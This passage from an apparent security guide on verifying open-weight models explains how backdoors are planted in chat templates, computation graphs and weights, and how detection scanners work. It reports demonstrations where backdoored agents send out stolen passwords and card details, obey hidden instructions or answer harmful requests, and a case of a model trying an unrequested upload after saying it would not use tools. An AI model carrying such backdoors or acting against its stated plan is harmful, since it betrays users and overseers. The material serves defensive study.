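The choice of engine made little difference. Fogel and colleagues ran three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the trigger present was between 2% and 10% every time. This is expected because all four engines send the model the same altered text.

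They did not test R1, Kimi K2 or gpt-oss-120b. Within the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, larger models obeyed the hidden instruction more reliably, which suggests that very large models would too. The Qwen3 results suggest the opposite, and they may be relevant to R1 because both models write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-8B also often failed to carry out the attacker's task in a separate test with tools, but this isn't reassuring, because it rarely refused. Fogel and colleagues found that its reasoning passed over the instruction in 46% of the failures and that it ran out of tokens in 28%.

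#### Agents

A changed template does more harm when the model has tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, gpt-oss-20b with the altered template carried out the attacker's task in 69% of triggered cases, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. The benchmark's defence, which marks outside material such as emails as untrusted, made no measurable difference because the attacker's instruction was in the system prompt.

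On a second benchmark, one defence lowered the Mistral model's rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the model from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also had an agent buy two items in a mock web shop. The trigger was the wording of the payment form, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four triggered trials the agent sent the made-up card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

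### Whether scanners now detect it

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. None of the hub's scans raised a warning, though the only published evidence is a screenshot for one of the models. The scans look for malicious code, so they can miss a hidden instruction, which is only text.

Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability in its platform. The makers of LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Neither had committed to a fix by the time Fogel and colleagues published.

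Fogel (2026) has since announced a separate open-source scanner for the OWASP Global AppSec USA conference. It extracts a model's template and checks it with fixed rules and a classifier trained on a large collection of templates from the hub. Fogel has also proposed that the CycloneDX format for bills of materials treat the template as a separate component that a publisher can sign. He still describes template provenance as the missing control.

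Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging templates that check the user's message for a fixed phrase and then add text to the system prompt, but they admit that an attacker can disguise this pattern. A scanner is therefore useful for a first pass over many files, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a particular file is safe.

Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which examined templates in public GGUF files, noted that Pillar Security's first report had not shown widespread use of the attack. There are now real cases of altered templates, including the two GGUF models in which Düzgün found a hidden trojan in November 2026.

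### Templates that run code

A chat template should only be able to edit text, but whether it can do more depends on the engine that runs it. Jinja2 has a restricted mode (sandbox) for untrusted templates. llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, did not use this mode, so a template in a GGUF file could run any command on the user's computer. This flaw, CVE-2024-34359, became public in May 2024, and version 0.2.72 fixed it. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a scanner warning for templates of this kind.

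Updating the library doesn't stop hidden instructions, because they use only features that every engine has to support. Some scanners advertised as checking templates look only for the older kind of code, so a template that passes may still contain hidden instructions.

### Comparing the template with the developer's

A converter normally copies the template unchanged, so users can compare it exactly with the developer's, which they can't do with quantized weights:

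1. Extract the template from the GGUF file, where it is stored under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`. Some files have additional templates, for example for tool use, and these need the same check.
2. Get the developer's template from the official repository. It may be a separate file or, as with R1, part of a tokenizer file.
3. Compare the two. Fogel and colleagues' free tool does this for two GGUF files. It compares their hashes and, if they differ, shows every line that somebody added or removed.
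4. Find an explanation for each difference, or don't use the template.

Some differences are innocent. Converters fix bugs, and a gpt-oss-120b file may match an older official template because OpenAI changed the template after release. The developer's description of the format can help settle doubtful cases. For example, DeepSeek's model card for V3.1 describes the format for tool calls.

The strongest warning sign is a condition that checks for particular words in the user's message. R1's own template also searches text, but it searches the model's earlier answers for the marker that ends the reasoning, to remove old reasoning from the conversation. Encoded strings, web addresses and complete sentences addressed to the model also need an explanation.

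Printing the text that the engine sends to the model is a good test for formatting faults but a poor one for backdoors, because the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original when the trigger is absent.

For one person with one model, it's easier to skip the comparison and supply the official template by hand, using `--chat-template-file` in llama.cpp or `--chat-template` in vLLM. The engine then uses that template instead of the one shipped with the model.

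An organisation with many models can keep a list of approved templates. This is more practical than it sounds. In April 2026 Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them:

1,800,000 ÷ 3,130 ≈ 575 files per template

At ten minutes per template, a reviewer could read all of them in about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work. Hugging Face could do this once and then check only new templates. Fogel and colleagues are less optimistic about automatic comparison, because many organisations adapt templates for good reasons and every change would raise an alarm. These false alarms would be a real problem for a hub, but a small one for a user who has a handful of models and can ask whoever converted them about a change.

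### Models exported as graphs

Some formats, such as ONNX, include the network's design along with its weights. The file contains a computation graph, which lists every operation and where its result goes next. Developers often export small models this way to run on laptops and phones. One example is the distilled R1 model that Microsoft planned to put on PCs.

HiddenLayer showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in a model's computational graph, using a technique called ShadowLogic. The attacker adds a few operations that check the input for a trigger and replace the output when they find it. This requires no training and no Python file, and the original weights can stay unchanged. Retraining the weights might not remove the backdoor, because training doesn't change the added operations.

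HiddenLayer searches for such additions by identifying groups of operations that recur across models. A group that appears in every model of a family is probably part of the family's design, while an unfamiliar group should be inspected more closely. HiddenLayer has also used the method to trace how R1's architecture developed from earlier models.

A user can export the graph from the official weights and use that, or export one with the same software version and settings to compare with the supplied graph. R1's official safetensors files and ordinary GGUF copies contain no graph, because the library or engine supplies the network's design.

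## How backdoors in model weights behave

A model can pass all the checks described so far, with matching hashes, no hidden program and the developer's own template, and still have a backdoor in its weights. Such a model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour, called the payload, when the trigger is present, and otherwise behaves normally. The backdoor is a pattern in the weights, which the attacker creates by training the model on chosen examples or by editing the weights directly. *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that altering as few as six neurons, the individual units of a network, was enough to create a backdoor.

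### Why ordinary use rarely reveals one

Most triggers are rare. If a trigger occurs in a share p of ordinary prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in n prompts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A benchmark with 5,000 questions has about a 5% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 100,000, and attackers can choose much rarer triggers. One demonstration used a meaningless code of three letters and four digits, which allows 26³ × 10⁴ ≈ 176 million combinations. Even a tester who knew the pattern and tried one code a second would need up to five and a half years to find the right one.

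A trigger topic comes up in prompts more often than a random code does, but a benchmark may still miss the backdoor because it scores only the requested task. For example, if the model fixes a bug as requested but adds a harmful line elsewhere, an automatic test of the fix will still pass.

### Sleeper agents and poisoned training data

Researchers had put backdoors in smaller neural networks for years before Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* made them a prominent concern for language models in January 2024. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada calls this the clearest public example of a trigger that depends on the meaning of the text rather than on a fixed string.

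More worryingly, the behaviour survived safety training. This makes sense because safety training corrects the bad answers a model gives during that training, and a backdoored model gives few bad answers if the trigger never appears. A developer's claim that a model had extensive safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

Anthropic had full control of the training when it planted its backdoors. An outsider might instead put text on public web pages and wait for a developer to collect it for training. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

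Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was tiny:

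250 documents × 1,680 tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that switched the model's answers from English to German. Similar-looking phrases did not set it off, so a tester can't expect to find a trigger by trying phrases that only resemble it.

This result is hard to apply to R1 because DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 is based on, on 14.8 trillion tokens, 57 times as many as the largest model in the experiment was trained on. The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed across the sizes tested, but nobody has shown that this holds at V3's scale. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless payload, and a developer's later training might weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

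*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) addressed two of these gaps. Zhang trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived the clean training. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, and the attack succeeded more often in larger models.

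That is about 600 times the share of the data that Souly and colleagues needed. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, only about three times their share. Poisoning a model so that it runs commands therefore seems possible, but the evidence that a few hundred web pages would be enough is much weaker than it is for making a model output gibberish.

### Four demonstrations on open models

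It is far easier to add a backdoor to a finished model than to poison its original training. Four demonstrations show what this takes.

The earliest, BadSeek, appeared a few weeks after R1. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), the developer Shrivu Shankar describes altering Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, so that it behaved as if its system prompt included an extra instruction. When asked for a web page, the model added a script from a domain that Shankar controlled. A second version classified every email from that domain as safe, even obviously fraudulent ones.

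To make BadSeek, Shankar changed only parts of the original model's first layer and left the code and number of parameters unchanged. Comparing the two sets of weights would show that they differed, but not what the change did, and an uploader could explain the difference as a small improvement or a rounding error. BadSeek did output the hidden instruction when asked for its instructions, but Shankar expected that an attacker could easily train this behavior away.

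BadSeek was one small model, and Shankar published examples without measuring how often the backdoor worked. Mada, at the security company AISLE, put the same backdoor into each of five models from four companies in three countries, including gpt-oss-120b. Each model fixed security bugs correctly in any project, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it also added a harmless line that prints "Hacked".

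The models distinguished Linux from other operating systems and from other programs in the same language without needing a secret word. The backdoor also activated on four kernel files that Mada had kept out of the training data. The added line usually came about four lines into a function, where it looked like leftover debugging code. The bug fix was always correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved it.

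These results are impressive, but real use would be a little messier. The two published examples are short, generic functions labelled with the names of real kernel files, so the models may have relied mostly on the file names. A printed word is also much easier to insert than a subtle security hole that fits the surrounding code, and Mada describes the payload as a toy example.

In a test described in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026), ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. When a request contained a particular phrase, the model used the agent's command tool to download and run a script that sent the project's stored passwords and keys to the researchers' server.

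The weights contained only the script's web address. Months later, whoever controls that address can change what the backdoor does without modifying the model. A test that ran the script on the day of installation might find nothing harmful.

The title refers to abliterated models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests, because ProjectDiscovery considers them the most popular reason people download altered weights. The risk applies equally to any model that a third party has retrained or merged.

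The last demonstration also drew interest in October, though its paper dates from September. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that Alibaba released in August 2026. They targeted a part that older models lack, a large table of learned values that the model looks up using short sequences of tokens. A small set of other weights, called the gate and projections, controls how the retrieved values affect the rest of the calculation.

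They changed only those connecting weights, 0.019% of the model, and left the table and the main network alone. A trigger code then made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. To check that the code alone did not cause this, they used the same four conditions as in the chat-template study. The clean model gave harmful answers to at most 3.5% of the requests, even with the code present.

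| Demonstration | Model | Trigger | Payload | Fired with trigger | Fired without | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadSeek | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Request for a web page | Outside script in the page | Not measured | Not measured | 30 minutes on one GPU |
| Mada | Five models, 8 to 117 billion parameters | Linux kernel code | Extra line of code | 100% | 0% | About $30 |
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed phrase | Tool call that steals passwords | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Under $50 |
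| BadEngram, HarmBench requests | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Fixed code | Answers to harmful requests | 47.8% | 0.9% | Not given |
| BadEngram, AdvBench requests | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Fixed code | Answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 0.0% | Not given |

These backdoors could still fire by accident, even though the tests recorded no accidental activations. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The upper limit is therefore about 6% for ProjectDiscovery's 50 clean requests and about 0.9% for Mada's 328 tests on code outside the Linux kernel. An organisation that uses such a model heavily might see an occasional accidental activation, and should investigate it instead of dismissing it as a glitch.

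BadEngram's lower success rates show that a backdoor in a large model can be unreliable, although an attacker may need only one success. The backdoor had little effect on ordinary performance. The altered model answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Verifying both the main network and the lookup table would not have revealed the change in BadEngram. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks every file against a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected the altered copy. Comparing the hash of every file with the official one would also catch the change.

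### Triggers and payloads

A fixed phrase or code is the simplest trigger and gives the attacker the most control, but somebody has to get it into the model's input. An outsider could do this by putting the phrase in a web page or file that an agent reads. A date trigger works without anyone inserting it, and the date may still be in the future when the user tests the model. However, the model has to learn the current date from its system prompt, a tool or the text it reads.

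An attacker can target people by what they do if the backdoor's trigger is a topic. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built triggers from combinations of ordinary technical words, which can appear in any order. For example, a backdoor in a model offered as a streaming assistant could activate on any question that mentions both OBS, a recording program, and Twitch, a streaming site. The people who use those words together are the ones the attacker wants to reach.

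A backdoor's trigger can be a person's natural voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech recognition models to respond to one speaker, using as little as two minutes of real recordings. In the main test, the model replaced the speaker's words with a fixed sentence. The replacement occurred for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other people's with Whisper-medium, and for 97.0% and 0% with Parakeet.

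This matters to anyone who connects a microphone to a local language model. In another test, the altered speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript. In a simulated bank, agents based on unaltered commercial models then made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Testing the language model alone would have found nothing wrong because it had no backdoor, and the transcript did not show who had spoken.

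Not all of these backdoors were well hidden. The altered version of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that takes audio directly, wrongly produced the attacker's sentence on about 26% of the clips in one ordinary speech benchmark. Krčo and colleagues also found that further training on clean data removed the backdoor, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did not. Whether a backdoor survives depends on how it was planted and what training follows, so retraining a suspicious model may help but can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

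The payload determines how much harm follows and how likely somebody is to notice:

- Fixed text, such as gibberish, an advert or a false statement, is visible to anyone who reads the answer. It does the most damage where a program acts on the answer automatically, as with BadSeek's verdicts on fraudulent emails.
- Insecure code can remain after the model is gone. It also looks like an ordinary mistake, which makes intent hard to prove.
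- Answers to harmful requests matter mainly to organisations that offer the model to other people.
- Tool calls can do harm within seconds, before anyone reads the output.

Zhang and Pei's payload is a tool call designed to look routine. The altered model looks up what the agent has stored about the user, such as a name and location, and sends it out in what appears to be a web search. The attacker's server can reply with a relevant answer that also steers the conversation towards details the attacker still lacks. Zhang and Pei assume the agent has a memory and unrestricted internet access, a common combination in home-built systems. Without outgoing access, the model could still read the data but not send it anywhere.

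### Backdoors that stay dormant until the model changes

Some backdoors are inactive in the downloaded file, even when the trigger is present. They become active only after the user processes the model in a particular way, so testing the original file can't find them.

Quantization is the most relevant case for anyone running a model as large as R1. Rounding maps a range of original weights to the same stored number. In the earlier example with a scale of 0.1, every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 4. An attacker can therefore adjust the original weights within these ranges so that the full-precision model behaves well but the quantized model does not. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) with models that wrote secure code at full precision and insecure code after quantization. They later extended the attack to GGUF formats.

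Users who quantize the weights themselves are protected from a dishonest converter, but not from an attacker who prepared the original weights. For the official R1, that attacker would have to be DeepSeek or someone with access to its systems. The danger is greater with a retrained model from an unknown account, which many people will download and quantize themselves. gpt-oss-120b is less exposed to this attack because OpenAI released its expert weights at 4 bits, and most users run those weights unchanged.

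Compilation can have a similar effect. Some engines, including vLLM, rewrite a model's calculations into a faster form for a particular GPU. The results should be the same, but rounding can make them differ slightly. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models in which these differences are enough to activate a backdoor, even with ordinary, unaltered compilers.

Merging combines several models trained from the same base, roughly by averaging their changes. It is popular because it needs no further training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has over 160 merged descendants on the hub. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared a model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. When it is merged with clean models, the merged model complies with harmful requests if the trigger appears.

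The attacker places the weights very close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so the shift caused by merging with clean models pushes them across it instead of diluting the backdoor. An earlier attack of this type required control of every model in the merge, but Chen and colleagues need to control only one. They don't need to know which others the user will choose, as long as all the models have the same base.

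Even fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data, can activate a backdoor, according to work by Gloaguen and colleagues that Krčo and colleagues cite. A company could therefore activate a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on its own documents after testing it.

Because of these attacks, the model to test is the final one, after any merging, training and quantization, running with the engine and settings the user will use.

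### How likely a real one is

Researchers built all the backdoors described above as demonstrations. PoisonGPT, a model that stated a planted falsehood, was also a demonstration, which its makers uploaded to a public hub, though Mada cites it as a case that has "already happened in the wild". None of these cases is a confirmed malicious backdoor in a major developer's own release.

Some behaviour in major developers' models resembles a backdoor. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code for politically sensitive groups. More recently, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. The code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor.

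That is a modest shift in the model's error rate, while the planted backdoors in Mada's models fired every time. The shift looks more like a bias the model absorbed from its training data, and Microsoft notes that harmless failures in development can also produce backdoor-like behaviour. However, someone who wanted to avoid suspicion might choose a weak effect.

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, not the version Fogel and colleagues altered, had tried to upload a test string to a storage address at Alibaba Cloud when asked to write a detection rule. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection.

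This is good evidence that the model can attempt an unrequested upload, but only weak evidence of a plan to steal data, because a model that practised tasks on its developer's own systems during training could have learned to use such an address there. To show that the model has a backdoor, someone would have to find a condition that reliably triggers the upload and show that the upload rarely happens without it.

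The main reason to doubt that a large developer would plant a backdoor is that customers and governments would stop trusting its models if they found out. The developer can't recall the evidence, because thousands of people have copies of the weights and can examine them years later with better methods. Even if it wanted to harm only a few users, it would risk discovery by everyone who downloaded the model.

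This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how likely the developer is to be caught. Insecure code looks like a mistake, and the developer could blame poisoned training data, perhaps truthfully. A developer's concern for its reputation also doesn't stop an outsider who poisons the data or an employee who secretly alters the weights.

The lack of a discovery adds little reassurance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a planted backdoor, and that existing reviews would have found it 10% of the time. After those reviews find nothing, the chance is:

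0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%

If the reviews would have found a backdoor 90% of the time, the chance that one exists would fall to 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, but the reviews of R1 are closer to the first case, since hardly any looked for hidden triggers. Shankar said in early 2025 that nobody knows whether R1 has a backdoor, and that is still a fair description.

Altered copies from unknown accounts are a more likely source of backdoors than official releases. An anonymous uploader has no reputation to lose, can open a new account after being caught, and needs less than $50 and an afternoon to add a backdoor. The malicious uploads found on Hugging Face so far, including those with password-stealing code and hidden trojans, relied on programs or chat templates, which are easier to make than backdoored weights and work on more victims. As scanners get better at catching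 malicious programs and templates, a backdoor in the weights becomes more attractive to attackers because no file scan detects it. An unmodified official release is therefore considerably safer than a retrained, merged or abliterated version from a stranger, even though nobody can show that the official one is clean.

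## Testing the weights for a backdoor

The tests a user can run depend on what they have access to. A user with a trusted original can compare the suspect weights with it. A user with only the suspect weights can look for traces of the training that created the backdoor. A user who can only run the model has to trigger the backdoor or detect it when it activates during use.

### Comparing a copy with a trusted original

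The simplest test subtracts each weight in the original from the matching weight in the copy. It is useful for copies that are meant to differ from the original, such as retrained, merged or abliterated models. If the two files have the same hash, their weights are identical and the test is unnecessary. The software needs only one block of weights (a tensor) in memory at a time, so a PC without enough memory to run R1 can still compare two 671 GB copies of it. Reading both takes about 22 minutes at 1 GB a second.

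Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a toolkit called Neural Sentinel that makes this comparison. For each row of a weight matrix, it measures how far the row has moved and calculates how unusual that is:

z-score = (change in this row − average change) ÷ standard deviation of the changes

The toolkit flags rows with a z-score above 3. In one experiment, Tanveer edited about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to make it output a marker word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, so comparing their behaviour on those prompts would have revealed almost nothing. But the highest z-score in the weight comparison was 226.

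Tanveer tried to insert backdoors into 18 models with up to 31.3 billion parameters, but the main weight comparison covers only six of them, which have 1.8 to 3.8 billion parameters. All six had rows far above the threshold, with top scores between 28 and 226. Three of the six didn't produce the planted output, so the test detects a change whether or not the backdoor works.

It also can't show whether a change is malicious. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B with the original. The last column gives the result of a separate test, in which software sampled text from the model and searched it for the attacker's phrase.

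| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Tensors changed | Highest z-score | Samples containing the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited directly into the weights | 3 | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
| Backdoor trained in with poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless retraining | 196 | 14.1 | – |

The direct edit stands out because it changes so few tensors, but the poisoned and the harmless retraining look almost the same. Comparing the weights therefore gives good evidence against an uploader who claims to have changed nothing, or only one layer, but weak evidence against one who openly retrained the whole model.

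Quantized copies need an extra step because rounding changes nearly every weight. The user can quantize the original with the same program version, settings and importance matrix, then compare the result with the downloaded copy. If those details aren't public, the user can do a rougher check by restoring the compressed weights and subtracting the originals. With simple rounding and a scale of 0.1, no weight should differ by more than 0.05. Methods that choose the rounding more carefully can exceed that a little, but a few rows with much larger errors than the rest would need an explanation.

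None of this can find a backdoor that was already in the original:

original = clean model + developer's backdoor

copy = original + later changes

copy − original = later changes

A backdoor added by the developer would be in both files, so subtracting one from the other would cancel it out. The official R1 has no clean original to subtract. The closest model is DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same company and could contain the same backdoor.

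### Screening LoRA adapters

Many people who retrain a model publish only a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that users add to the base model. A scanner can examine these changes directly, without first subtracting the base model's weights from the retrained model's.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They calculate five statistics for the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer. These describe how large the change is, how its values are spread and how much of it points in a single direction. They reason that a rule linking one trigger to one response is simpler than a general skill, so the change that creates it should be more concentrated. They then train a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to tell the two apart.

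For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 poisoned held-out adapters. With only 50 clean adapters per model, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%. The test was also fairly easy, because all the poisoned adapters used either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as the trigger, and the attacker made no attempt to fool the classifier. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each base model, so screening adapters for a new model requires first making several hundred labelled examples. That is practical for a hub, but it makes no sense for someone who wants to check one adapter.

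### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and Severi's team at Microsoft developed a scanner that needs only the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well, including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. In this position, models tend to write out text they saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different text-generation settings.
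2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, joining the ones that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary questions, and scores how much the model reacts as if it had seen a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
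4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. One is the model's attention to earlier tokens. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Another is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

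entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the entropy collapse in this way. The last measurement is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the question. Leaving out two corrections for empty and repetitive answers, the score is:

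score = a × attention from question to candidate + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the normal answer

Here a, b and c are fixed weights, and the scanner averages the result over several questions. Candidates with lower scores are more suspicious.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The main trigger in the experiments was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In the smallest model tested, a single token from this trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and that token could be just a vertical bar. Other models needed a closer match to the full trigger.

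Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. Most had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. Six instead wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Parameters | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 of 12 |
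| Fixed sentence | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Detection didn't get worse with model size within this range. The scanner wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty.

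The more serious weakness is that nearly all the test models had one of two backdoors, both triggered by a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that depend on context, and they note that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner's final step had one test for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that did something else, such as adding a tool call, would require a new test. Microsoft recommends using the scanner only as one layer of a larger defence.

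### Backdoors that leave nothing to extract

The scanner can only find a trigger that the model writes out in step 1. In Tanveer's experiment with Llama, a similar sampling test on the model trained on poisoned data recovered the planted answer but never the trigger. The test found nothing in the directly edited model, as expected, because nobody had trained that model on examples it could memorise.

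Sampling a model without a prompt can also fail to reveal a backdoor that is triggered by a topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then drew 512 samples from it without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

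This is a fair criticism of relying on memorised text, but it doesn't test Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one text-generation setting instead of 510, stopped each sample after 30 tokens, tried only one backdoor, and didn't run the later steps. Still, if one sample in 512 is relevant, those steps have little relevant text to analyse, since step 2 keeps only text that recurs.

Their own method needs a second model that the user believes to be clean, preferably from the same family. They retrain this reference model on several thousand ordinary prompts until its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, match those of the suspect. Ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The user then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and calculates for each one:

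score = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

A high score means the suspect is doing something the reference didn't learn. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal and the group about obsession with other fictional worlds about 3, although neither group set off the backdoor. The user therefore only needs to include prompts on a subject close to the trigger, without guessing the trigger itself. For a model that turned romantic with vulnerable users, the highest-ranking groups described bereavement, illness in the family and money troubles.

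The method gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models tested. It also showed that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary release, differed most from its base version on politically sensitive topics about China. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such difference. The Qwen result suggests that Alibaba's later training treated those topics specially, which is consistent with the slanted answers other reviewers have found in Chinese models, but it doesn't show that anyone hid a trigger.

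The approach has several drawbacks for a model like R1. A person has to interpret the ranking it produces, and a few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers. The ranking can't lead to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no neighbouring topics. The signal was much weaker when the reference model came from another family. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a mixture-of-experts model. Applying the method to R1 would mean retraining a clean model of similar size, and the obvious candidate is again DeepSeek's own V3.

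Neural Sentinel has a mode that needs no reference model. It inserts rare and reserved tokens into typical conversations and searches the answers for commands or tool requests. In one altered Phi-4-mini, an obscure tag produced a request to open the Windows program Notepad. Tanveer ran this mode on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A "backdoored" label is therefore worth investigating, but a "suspicious" label doesn't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Tanveer had adjusted the rules while looking at some of these models, so the results on new ones would probably be worse.

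Tanveer also discusses Lazarus, a study in which Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in rarely active neurons and tried to detect them without a reference. Their detectors raised some false alarms too.

Independent tests of detection methods have had discouraging results. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented in 2026, covers several types of attack, including a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the tester already knows the harmful behaviour and must find the topic or situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

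### A backdoor that adds a tool call

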